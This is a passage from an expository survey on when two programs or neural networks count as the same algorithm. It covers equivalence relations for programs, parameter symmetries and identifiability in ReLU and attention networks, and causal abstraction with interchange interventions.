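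| What has to match for every n | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Same | Different method, but equivalent |
| The output and the growth of the running time | Equivalent | Not equivalent |
| The output and the exact running time | Equivalent | Not equivalent |
| Everything an observer can detect, including running totals | Not equivalent | Not equivalent |

Gurevich and Huggins recommend none of the four for all purposes, and they point out that one could put memory in place of time.

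Exact running time is a strict standard, under which removing an instruction that does nothing changes the algorithm. Comparing only how running time grows is closer to how computer scientists talk, since they say that mergesort takes time proportional to n log n and leave the exact number of steps to each implementation. But this standard ignores constant factors, so a program can be equivalent to one that takes a million times as long for every n. Yanofsky's relations are looser still, since they can equate a program that does ten additions with one that does 1,023.

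### Disagreement and purpose

Blass and colleagues argue that no equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". They consider only programs that work in small steps, make no choices and do not interact with anything while running. This restriction strengthens their argument, because an equivalence relation that suited all programs would also suit these.

Their first difficulty concerns the language the programs are written in. If a Turing machine represents a number as a row of that many marks, the natural way for it to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method become the same program. If the two versions are different algorithms, that program expresses both, and it is no longer clear that a program always has the same algorithm as itself. Blass and colleagues avoid this problem by using abstract state machines,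 which can treat division as a single step.

Blass and colleagues also discuss cases where competent people can disagree. Euclid's method normally divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. A variant uses the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller, above or below. For 8 and 5, the usual version produces the remainders 3, 2 and 1, while the variant produces only 2 and 1, because 8 is 2 away from 10. Mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, and they use the same name when the method finds common divisors of polynomials. People can also disagree about whether quicksort is the same algorithm when it picks its dividing element at random as when it takes the median of the first, middle and last elements, or whether sorting numbers upward and sorting them downward are the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues add that the inventor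 of an algorithm is more likely than the person who modifies it to call the modified version "really the same".

These cases count against a single standard, but disagreement alone is weak evidence. In *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions*, Bergstra and Middelburg reply that people are bound to disagree as long as there is no exact definition. A definition could settle the disputed cases, as the definition of "computable" did for functions.

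The argument from purpose is harder to answer because it applies even to a single person who is consistent. Suppose program Q turns a text x into a text y, and program P turns y into the final result. One way to combine them is to run Q, store all of y, and then run P on it. Another is to start P immediately and rerun Q from the beginning whenever P needs a character of y, keeping only that character. If y has 1,000 characters and P reads each once, the first method runs Q once and stores 1,000 characters, while the second runs Q 1,000 times and stores one character at a time. In the case Blass and colleagues describe, P and Q each use little memory and take time proportional to the length of their input. The first method keeps the time low but may need much more memory. The second keeps memory use low, but its time can grow with the square of the length.

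A programmer who is short of memory has to treat these as different algorithms, but with plenty of memory and time, the same programmer could regard the choice between them as an implementation detail. A mathematician who uses the method in a proof may care only about the idea behind it and the assumptions it needs. For Euclid's method, the important assumption is that one can always divide and get a remainder "smaller" than the divisor, for both numbers and polynomials.

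No single equivalence relation can suit both a programmer who needs to distinguish two programs and a mathematician who needs to equate them. Requirements can be combined, so if one relation preserves time and another preserves memory, requiring both gives a third equivalence relation. But a relation that preserved everything that matters to anybody would separate almost all programs with different texts, since even the length of variable names can affect compilation. The mathematician could then no longer say that two programs use the same method. If programs instead counted as the same whenever anyone had a reason to equate them, the relation would erase differences that the programmer needs.

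### One buffer, two programs

A published exchange about a small piece of software shows how much depends on what the standard leaves out. *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lamport, 1994) considers a buffer, which stores incoming items until it can send them on in order of arrival. The buffer has N slots arranged in a ring. With four slots, the first four items go into slots 0 to 3, and the fifth goes into slot 0 once that slot is free.

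One program for the buffer has two processes, meaning parts that can run at the same time. A receiver puts items into the buffer and counts them with a variable p. A sender takes items out and counts them with a variable g. The difference p − g is the number of items waiting, so the receiver pauses when p − g equals N and the sender pauses when p − g equals 0.

The other program has N processes, one for each slot. Each process repeatedly fills its slot and empties it again. There are no overall counters. Each process has one bit that it flips when it fills its slot, and another that it flips when it empties it. A process finds out whether it is its turn by comparing its bit with its neighbor's. Slot 0 is next when its bit equals that of the last slot, and any other slot is next when its bit differs from that of the slot before it. For four slots, the filling bits correspond to the counter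 p like this:

| Items received (p) | Bits of slots 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Next slot to fill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 |

Lamport proves the two programs equivalent by writing each as a logical formula that describes its possible sequences of states. He first rewrites both formulas without the division into processes. He then adds each program's variables to the other, where they only record what has happened and don't affect how the program runs. The two programs now have the same variables, and he shows that every step of one is a step of the other. The formulas hide p, g and the bits, so the theorem concerns only the input, the output and the contents of the buffer. Lamport concludes that processes are part of how someone writes an algorithm down, and compares the two programs to 2 + 2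 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

Gurevich and Huggins confirm the equivalence in another way. They translate the programs into an early version of abstract state machines and match them step by step. The states can't be matched one to one, because p and g can grow forever while the bits have only finitely many combinations. They therefore treat two states of the two-process program as the same if they have the same number of waiting items, their values of g leave the same remainder when divided by 2N, and everything else agrees. Once these states are merged, each step of one program corresponds to a step of the other.

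They then list ways in which the programs are not equivalent. On a computer with limited memory, the two-process program's counters eventually become too large to store, while the N-process program's bits never do. The two-process program shares N + 2 memory locations between its processes, and the N-process program shares 2N. For a buffer with 100 slots, that is 102 locations against 200, so the N-process program costs more if users pay for each shared location. It also costs more if there is a charge for each process that accesses a channel, because all its processes use both the input and the output.

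These differences don't contradict Lamport's theorem, because his formulas hide them. In his later comments on the paper, Lamport says that processes are just one way of viewing a system's state, and he criticizes how Gurevich and Huggins wrote their proof, which was meant for human readers and not fully formal. His own paper also gives a reason to care about the difference between the programs. Each process in the N-process version has only three bits of internal state instead of an unlimited counter, so the program can be checked automatically by model checking. The equivalence is useful because it lets engineers replace one program with another that is better for some purpose.

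### Chains of small changes

Blass and colleagues also argue against transitivity, using chains of small changes like Doubrovinski's chain from quicksort to mergesort. These examples are meant to work even for one person with one fixed purpose.

A teacher, for example, might sort exam papers by dealing them into small piles, putting each pile in order by insertion sort, and then merging the piles two at a time. This is mergesort if each pile holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single pile holds them all. A slight change in pile size seems to be only a matter of convenience, but for a fixed number of papers, enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

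Blass and colleagues give several more chains:

- Quicksort can use the median of three elements to divide the list, or of five, or of seven. When the number reaches the length of the list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting.
- Quicksort can also leave short stretches of the list unsorted and finish with one pass of insertion sort. Lengthening these stretches little by little leads to insertion sort alone.
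- The two programs for the tree of 63 questions are connected by programs that look up the first k answers together and then follow the tree one question at a time. Raising k from 1 to 63 leads from one program to the other, even if the states record which questions each program has used.
- A programmer can lengthen the names of variables until each is as long as *War and Peace*. At some point a compiler will fail to read the program, but that point differs from one compiler to another.

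The sorting chains are a weaker argument when programs have to handle lists of every length. Blass and colleagues note that raising a fixed pile size from 1 to 2 to 3 never reaches insertion sort, because a long enough list still fills more than one pile. Starting from insertion sort and dealing the papers into 2, 4 or 8 piles never reaches mergesort either. For a list of length n, the running time grows in proportion to n log n if the pile size is fixed, but it can grow in proportion to n² if the number of piles is fixed, because the piles get longer as the list does. Someone who counts programs as the same algorithm only if their running times grow at the same rate therefore has a reason to place the boundary between the two series.

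The chain of questions has no such line, because the tree has a fixed size. An equivalence relation must either count all 63 programs as the same algorithm or separate some program from a neighbor that hardly differs from it. Neither choice matches intuition. Any exact rule for when grains of sand make a heap also conflicts with intuition, yet people often use exact cutoffs for vague words, as when a law sets an age for adulthood. The chains show that "no important difference" is not a transitive relation, so nobody can build a standard just by collecting such judgments. An exact standard may still be possible, but it will sometimes draw lines that look arbitrary. Doubrovinski's distance between programs makes that arbitrariness explicit, since someone has to pick the threshold.

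### Whether algorithms are mathematical objects

Dean raises a different objection, about the things the relation is supposed to define. He uses "algorithmic realism" for the view that algorithms are mathematical objects, like numbers and sets. Computer scientists seem to assume this view when they use "MergeSort" as a name and prove statements about what it names.

Dean thinks the best argument for realism comes from the use of algorithms in proofs. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that the 39-digit number 2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime, without trying possible divisors. His method applies to numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1, where p is an odd prime. It starts with 4, then squares the latest number and subtracts 2, repeating this step until it has been done p − 2 times. The number 2ᵖ − 1 is prime exactly when it divides the last result. For p = 5, the number to test is 31. It's enough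 to keep the remainders after division by 31, which are 4, 14, 8 and 0. The last remainder is 0, so 31 is prime.

This calculation doesn't look like a search for divisors, so it counts as a proof only if someone has proved that the method works. To do that, a mathematician can describe the method as a set of states, each with a counter and a current value, and a rule that leads from one state to the next. The correctness proof is then about an ordinary mathematical structure, and one might say that Lucas's algorithm is simply that structure.

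But other structures would work equally well. The counter could run up instead of down, and the values could be full numbers instead of remainders. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this problem for numbers. Set theory can define 2 as a set with two members or as a set with one member. Both definitions give the right arithmetic, and nothing seems to make one the correct definition rather than the other. A particular machine also has properties that nobody attributes to the algorithm, such as an exact number of internal states.

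Dean argues that equivalence classes move this problem elsewhere. They don't favor any one machine, but somebody still has to choose the set of programs and the relation that sorts them. He thinks the way computer scientists use names like "MergeSort" doesn't determine either choice. Computer scientists rarely need to decide whether two programs express the same algorithm, so there are few agreed answers to test a proposal against.

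This is a strong argument against the claim that "mergesort" has always meant one particular class of programs. It is a much weaker argument against defining an equivalence relation for a stated purpose. A proof that a method is correct, or that its running time grows at a certain rate, holds for every program it applies to, whatever the method's name refers to. Number theorists likewise prove theorems without answering Benacerraf's question about which objects the numbers are.

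### Several relations instead of one

Blass and colleagues call an all-purpose notion of sameness "pie in the sky", but they expect useful notions to exist for particular purposes. A defender of equivalence classes can accept this and say what each relation is for. Then one person can equate A with B because they have the same output and running time, another can distinguish them because their subtotals differ, and both are right. They contradict each other only if they don't say which standard they are using. The same applies to claims about networks, which also require choosing a level of detail.

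Bergstra and Middelburg take this position. They replace Milner's hypothesis that one relation captures algorithmic sameness with the weaker hypothesis that a family of relations captures it to different degrees. They work out an example for very simple programs that read and set single bits and can jump forward but never back. Their relation is the one generated by four kinds of change:

- replacing a program with another that behaves in the same way when it runs;
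- exchanging 0 and 1 throughout in a bit that the program uses only for intermediate results;
- renumbering the bits used for intermediate results;
- swapping two consecutive instructions when their order never affects their combined result.

Under Bergstra and Middelburg's definition, equivalent programs compute the same function in the same number of steps. The researchers are unsure whether replacing a useless instruction with one that only moves to the next line also preserves the algorithm, and they leave this change out of their definition.

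Bergstra and Middelburg also define a looser relation, which compares what programs do on the inputs they can actually receive, and show that it is too loose. In their example, one program tests whether its input makes a certain logical formula true, and outputs 1s if it does and 0s if it doesn't. A second program runs the same test but outputs 0s in both cases. If no input makes the formula true, the two programs do exactly the same thing on every run, so the looser relation equates them. Bergstra and Middelburg find it inconceivable that anyone would call them the same algorithm, because the first provides for a case that the second ignores. They conclude that any better relation must be stricter than this one.

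Middelburg later found that the restriction to bits was hard to remove from this approach, so his 2024 paper takes a different one. It starts from proto-algorithms, which can work on any kind of data. A proto-algorithm is a flowchart together with a meaning for each of its boxes, which take in the input, perform operations, carry out yes-or-no tests or give the output. Middelburg's three relations on proto-algorithms, from strict to loose, are:

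| Relation | What has to match | A difference it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | The whole flowchart and the effect of each box | The names of boxes and data |
| Algorithmic equivalence | Each can simulate the other step by step | Two identical boxes that lead to the same place, instead of one |
| Computational equivalence | The same, but leaving out the steps that are tests | Testing the same condition twice in a row |

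He regards the first and last as bounds and algorithmic equivalence as the likely candidate for sameness of algorithms. He proves that algorithmically equivalent proto-algorithms take the same number of steps on matching inputs.

The definition of algorithmic equivalence is looser than it appears, however. It pairs inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs, but it allows any intermediate state of one run to be paired with any intermediate state of another. If two proto-algorithms compute the same function and take the same number of steps as each other on every input, pairing their states step by step satisfies the definition, no matter what the programs do at those steps. For example, a program could have the same loop as A but compute n(n + 1)/2 on the first pass and idle for the remaining n − 1 passes. It would be algorithmically equivalent to A by this definition, even though it uses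 C's method rather than summing.

Requiring paired steps to perform the same operation would exclude the idling program. But it would also separate programs that differ only in the order of two independent operations, and Middelburg counts such programs as equivalent.

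## Weight changes that leave a network's function intact

Programs can differ in length, variables and structure, so it is hard to list all the ways of rewriting them. Neural networks with the same architecture are easier to compare. An architecture fixes the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the rule each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Networks with the same architecture differ only in their weights and biases, where a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum before applying the rule. Together, these are the network's parameters, usually written θ, and f(θ, x) is the network's output for input x.

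Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a parameter symmetry as a group of transformations g of the parameters such that f(gθ, x) = f(θ, x) for every g, every θ and every x. As with programs, the group's orbits divide all the networks of one architecture into non-overlapping classes. The definition excludes changes that preserve the output only on some batch of data or only for certain weights.

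### Reordering, rescaling and changes of basis

The simplest symmetry is reordering the units within a layer. The next layer adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can leave the network's function unchanged because ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z) for any positive λ. A unit with incoming weight 2, bias −4 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3·ReLU(2x − 4) to the next layer. At x = 5 its activation is 6 and its contribution is 18. Halving the incoming weight and the bias and doubling the outgoing weight makes the contribution 6·ReLU(x − 2), so at x = 5 the activation is 3 and the contribution is still 18. Both versions contribute nothing up to x = 2 and rise with slope 6 after that. Changing the original unit into one that contributes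 2·ReLU(x + 4) is not a symmetry, because the two contributions are equal at x = 5 but differ at x = 1, where the new unit gives 10 and the original gives 0.

The factor λ must be positive, because a negative one would switch the unit on where it used to be off. Some networks use tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. A tanh unit can't be rescaled like this, but because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

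Language models have larger symmetries in their attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes two lists of numbers, a query for one token and a key for another. The head multiplies the matching entries and adds the products to get a score, which controls how much information passes between the two tokens. A query of (3, 1) and a key of (2, 4) give 6 + 4 = 10. Suppose we change the weights so that every query has its second entry added to its first, and every key has its first entry subtracted from its second. The query is now (4, 1) and the key is (2, 2), but the score is still 8 + 2 = 10.

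Applying any invertible matrix to the queries and the matching inverse to the keys leaves the network's function intact. This is a change of basis, which expresses the same information in different coordinates. Zhao and colleagues list a second symmetry of this kind, between the weights that compute what a head passes on and the weights that read it. The heads can also be reordered. ReLU units allow less mixing because ReLU acts on each unit separately, while no such function acts between the query and key weights.

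All these changes have counterparts in ordinary programming. Reordering units is like renaming variables, and rescaling a unit is like storing a length in centimeters instead of meters and converting it whenever the program reads it.

### Copies and idle units

The unit in the example can also be split in two. Give both copies the original incoming weight and bias, and divide the outgoing weight of 3 between them:

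| Version | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight | Activation at x = 5 | Contribution at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −4 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Rescaled | 1 | −2 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Split, first copy | 2 | −4 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Split, second copy | 2 | −4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The copies contribute 6 + 12 = 18, and the total matches the original for every other x too. One could say that the algorithm hasn't changed, because the second copy only repeats a calculation that the first has already done. Yanofsky's relations equate programs that differ in this way. But the split network does more arithmetic, and it responds differently when researchers switch off single units, as they often do to find out which ones matter. At x = 5, switching off the original unit removes 18 from the total, while switching off one copy removes only 6 or 12.

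Some units can be removed without changing the function a network computes. A unit whose outgoing weights are all 0 computes an activation that nothing uses, like dead code in a program. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias, and with outgoing weights of 5 and −5, always cancel. Removing such units changes the number of parameters, so it isn't a parameter symmetry of a fixed architecture. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes functional equivalence within one architecture from functional equivalence between architectures.

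*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation that also covers networks of different widths. Two networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) are symmetry-equivalent if a finite series of function-preserving steps connects them. These steps include reordering or rescaling units, splitting a unit into copies or merging copies, and adding or removing units that cancel.

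For ReLU networks, they also give a test that doesn't require finding the series. The graph of a ReLU unit bends where its total is zero. The test adds up the strengths of all the units that bend in the same place and collects the remainder, which is a straight line or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Two networks are symmetry-equivalent exactly when all these sums and the remainders match. The three versions of the example all bend at x = 2, where the slope rises by 6 in each (2 × 3, 1 × 6, and 2 × 1 + 2 × 2).

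This relation is very loose. A function determines where its graph bends, how sharply, and what straight part remains, so any two ReLU networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function pass the test. "Same algorithm" would then mean no more than "same function". Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their steps capture every functional equivalence in networks generally. The networks that the relation equates can also look very different inside. In one comparison, Theiss and colleagues measured how similar a network's activations were for each pair of inputs, and found that the patterns of similarity were nearly uncorrelated between two networks that computed exactly the same function. A single idle unit can cause this if its incoming weights are large enough for its activations to dominate the rest.

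### When the function determines the weights

If a network has no duplicate or idle units, its function may determine its weights almost completely. A network is minimal if no smaller network of the same kind computes the same function. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that the function of a minimal network with one hidden layer of tanh units determines all its weights, except that the units can be reordered and their signs flipped. Two such networks that compute the same function therefore lie in the same orbit. In 1993 Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the result to deeper tanh networks, under some conditions on the weights. For these networks, the function also determines the number of layers and the number of units in each.

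Most later theorems exclude some exceptional weights. Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, show why with the function f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6x, and multiplying a by some nonzero number and dividing b by it turns one pair into the other. The same kind of rescaling connects any two pairs with the same nonzero product. But the pairs (5, 0) and (0, 7) both give the function that is always 0, and no such rescaling turns one into the other. This exception arises only when ab = 0, which has probability zero for a pair drawn at random from a continuous range.

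Tran and colleagues call a symmetry group maximal if it captures all functional equivalences outside an exceptional set of this kind, defined by polynomial equations such as ab = 0. They point out that there is always some group whose orbits are the classes of functionally equivalent parameters, including the exceptions, but it can usually be described only by listing its transformations case by case. They report that researchers have recently found maximal groups for multi-head attention layers.

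ReLU networks have more exceptions than tanh networks, and several papers from 2026 work out what they are. One source of exceptions is the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. It means that turning a unit around, by reversing the signs of its incoming weights and bias, changes its contribution only by a straight line. If one turns several units around and the lines cancel, the function stays the same. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two networks with three hidden units each:

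- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The two networks agree on every input. At x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4, for example, the first gives 7 + 0 + 0 − 6 = 1 and the second gives 0 + 6 + 5 − 10 = 1. The units that are active in one are exactly those that are inactive in the other, so no reordering or positive rescaling connects the two. But the networks agree only because the straight lines cancel exactly, and they would not cancel if one of the weights were 1.01 instead of 1. Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer, this is the only symmetry besides reordering and positive rescaling. Any choice of weights can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries left.

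A network's parameters are identifiable if reordering and rescaling them gives every other set of parameters that computes the same function in the same architecture. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that identifiable parameters exist in every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. These parameters fill whole regions of parameter space, so a network inside such a region stays identifiable if its weights change by a small enough amount.

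The same architecture can also have whole regions of minimal networks that are not identifiable. Sussmann's result therefore has no simple counterpart for deep ReLU networks, even if one excludes a few exceptional weights. Grillo and Montúfar construct such networks with two units in the last hidden layer that are always active, because their inputs are never negative and their incoming weights and biases are all positive. ReLU doesn't change the values of these units, so one can mix them like the entries of queries and keys. Suppose their activations are p and q, and one output uses p while another uses q. The first unit could compute p + q/2 instead, and the output that uses p could subtract q/2. Both units are still necessary, but infinitely many pairs would give the same function.

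How much of the space of weights is identifiable? Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, answer this for networks with two hidden layers in which the first has no more units than there are inputs. Apart from an exceptional set, such a network fails to be identifiable exactly when the weights and biases going into the second hidden layer show at least one of these patterns:

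- Some unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
- Some unit has only positive ones, so it is always active.
- Every unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and its other weights and its bias are all negative.

In the third pattern, the network's function doesn't determine exactly where a first-layer unit switches on. For example, in ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1), the first inner unit switches on at x₁ = 0, but the outer unit stays at 0 until x₁ is greater than 1. The first inner unit can therefore switch on later. In ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂) − 0.5), it switches on at x₁ = 0.5, and the network computes the same function.

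Gegenfurtner and colleagues also bound the share of all weight settings that are identifiable. With ten units in each hidden layer, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5%. With two units in the first hidden layer and 100 in the second, it is less than two in a million, because at least one of the 100 units is almost certain to be always active or never active. These figures apply to weights drawn at random with both signs equally likely, and trained weights may be distributed differently.

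An efficient procedure can decide whether any two networks in this family compute the same function, again leaving out exceptional weights. No procedure can do this for programs in general. Deeper networks are harder to analyze because one can't check them piece by piece. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that a network's first two layers can be identifiable together, and so can its second and third, even though all three combined are not.

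### Networks of different depth

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, compare two networks that have different numbers of layers:

- ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))
- ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The networks 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) both return 0 when x is negative, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is larger. At x = 5, the first computes 1 − ReLU(−4) = 1 and the second computes 5 − 4 = 1. Reordering, rescaling and splitting units never change the number of layers, so they can't turn the first network, which has two hidden layers, into the second, which has one.

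Zhang and Bölcskei found a set of transformations that does connect all such pairs, apart from some degenerate networks. They translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1 and "x or y" has the value x + y, capped at 1. Two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of the logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. Networks whose weights are not whole numbers need extra axioms. The axiom that "x or y" equals "y or x" corresponds to reordering units, while others correspond to changes that span three or more layers. Some of the intermediate formulas don't correspond to any network.

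Doubrovinski's theorem rules out any finite list of transformations that can turn any program into any other that computes the same function. ReLU networks are more manageable because the functions they compute have graphs made of finitely many straight pieces. But a complete set of transformations is of little use for telling algorithms apart. If every transformation that Zhang and Bölcskei describe preserves the algorithm, then all networks that compute the same function run the same algorithm.

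### Is an orbit an algorithm?

A stricter proposal allows only reordering, rescaling and, in attention layers, changes of basis. Two networks would then run the same algorithm if and only if some combination of these changes turns one network's weights into the other's.

Where the identifiability theorems hold, two networks of the same architecture that agree on all inputs are the same up to these symmetries, so they don't count as different algorithms. By contrast, the two programs that add the numbers from 1 to n compute the same function by different algorithms, one by repeated addition and the other by a formula. Networks can do this only if they have different architectures, like the two networks that cap x at 1, or weights that the theorems don't cover, like Ramakrishnan's pair.

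Networks can also use different algorithms for the same task if they agree only on the inputs that belong to the task. A standard example is XOR, which should return 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 if both or neither are. Theiss and colleagues describe six ReLU networks with two hidden units that ordinary training found for this task. The six fall into two families, which compute different functions. It's easy to write down two such solutions:

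| Network | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first network computes the distance between the inputs. The second adds them and subtracts the excess when both are 1. The two networks have the same architecture and give the same answers on the task's four inputs, but they compute different functions because they disagree on other inputs. The theorems assume agreement on every possible list of real numbers, so they don't apply here. Most tasks that interest researchers also cover only some of the possible inputs. The studies of addition in language models, for example, covered a limited set of sums, so the theorems can't settle whether those models use the Clock algorithm or a collection of heuristics.

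The orbit proposal is safe as a sufficient condition for two networks to count as the same algorithm. Within an orbit, corresponding ReLU units switch on for the same inputs and make the same contributions, and every attention score is the same. Two small differences can remain, but neither affects how the network computes its present output. Rescaling by a factor such as 3 can change the last digits of a result because of rounding. A rescaled network can also develop differently if training continues, because the size of each adjustment depends on the current weights and activations.

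The proposal is much too strict as a necessary condition. Adding one idle unit to a network changes its architecture, so the new network can't lie in the original's orbit, even though few people would say that it runs a different algorithm. Allowing transformations that copy units, add idle units or change the depth solves this problem, but leads toward counting all networks that compute the same function as one algorithm.

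Even that looser standard fails for networks trained separately. Two networks that start from different random weights almost never compute exactly the same function on all inputs. Their outputs will differ slightly even where both give the right answer, and perhaps greatly on inputs unrelated to the task. Since no function-preserving transformation can connect them, every trained network would count as a different algorithm. Yet researchers want to say that two such networks both add by the Clock algorithm. To say so, they have to compare each network with a description of the algorithm and decide which of the network's internal values must match which steps.

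## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. The network implements the algorithm if the two respond in matching ways to interventions, which are changes to their internal values, so correct answers alone are not enough. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports a limit on what answers can reveal about 50 networks trained on a small image task. Any method that only observes the networks' answers will mispredict at least 36% of the tested interventions for some network that fits the observations, however many observations it has.

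### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from those of other variables. Program A, which adds the numbers from 1 to n in ascending order, becomes a causal model if each running total is a variable. For n = 5 there are five totals, and the mechanism of the third is "take the second total and add 3". Running the model means computing all the values in order.

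An intervention overrides a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces the mechanism with a fixed value. Suppose we set the second total to 10. Program A then adds 3, 4 and 5 and returns 22. Program B, which adds the numbers in descending order, then adds 3, 2 and 1 and returns 16. The two programs return the same output for every input, but they respond differently to the same intervention.

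More general interventions change a mechanism without fixing its value. For example, one could set the tens digit of a total to 0 and let the program compute the other digits as before, so that 273 becomes 203. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls any such operation an interventional. It then considers only sets of operations that behave like hard interventions in two ways. Changes to two different things must have the same result in either order, and when the same thing is changed twice, the result must be the same as if only the second change had been made. Setting digits meets both conditions, but flipping a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

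Now take a detailed model L, such as a network, and a simpler model H, such as an algorithm. To compare them we need a map τ from the states of L to the states of H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here Lᵢ is L after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables. On the left side, we intervene on L, run it, and convert the result into a state of H. On the right side, we convert the intervention and carry it out on H directly, and the two results must agree. Supplying an input is an intervention on the input variables, so the equation covers ordinary runs as well. Milner's simulations compare only ordinary runs, while an exact transformation must also match runs with other interventions.

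### A network that compares two pairs

The main example in Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper is a task from psychology. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match, which they do if both contain equal objects or both contain unequal objects. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, and psychologists have used it to test for abstract reasoning.

A circuit can solve the task with three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With four inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, the circuit computes

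- B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), which compares the first pair;
- B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), which compares the second pair;
- C = XNOR(B₁, B₂), which is the answer.

The same paper gives a small ReLU network for the task. Its first layer has two units for each pair:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let s = h₁ + h₂ and t = h₃ + h₄. For inputs of 0 and 1, s is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and t does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s), s and t. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and applies ReLU. An output of 0 means "match" (C = 1), and a positive output means "no match" (C = 0). On two inputs the network and the circuit go through these values:

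| | Input (1, 0, 0, 0) | Input (1, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Second layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Total at the output unit | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| Output after ReLU | 0.01 (no match) | 0 (match) |
| B₁, B₂ and C in the circuit | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last two weights have to be −0.99. With +0.99, the second input would give 1.98 and so the wrong answer. With −1, the first input would give 0, which is also wrong.

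To show that the network implements the circuit, we assign each variable of the circuit its own group of units. The group for B₁ is h₁ and h₂, and B₁ is 1 when the two are equal. The group for B₂ is h₃ and h₄, and its value follows the same rule. The group for C is the output unit, and the second layer is in no group. A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation that comes from such a grouping, in which no unit belongs to two groups.

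We can test the grouping by combining runs from the table. Suppose the network runs on (1, 0, 0, 0), but we replace h₃ and h₄ with 1 and 0, their values from the run on (1, 0, 1, 0). The first layer then holds 1, 0, 1, 0, and the network outputs 0, a match. The corresponding change in the circuit sets B₂ to 0 while B₁ is already 0, so C becomes 1, also a match. Researchers call this kind of replacement an interchange intervention. The input the network is running on is the base, and the input that supplies the new values is the source.

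The agreement holds for every other choice of base and source, because the output depends only on s and t, each of which is 0 or 1. When s and t are equal, the total is 0 or −1.98 and the network outputs a match. When they differ, the total is 0.01 and the network outputs no match. The circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network.

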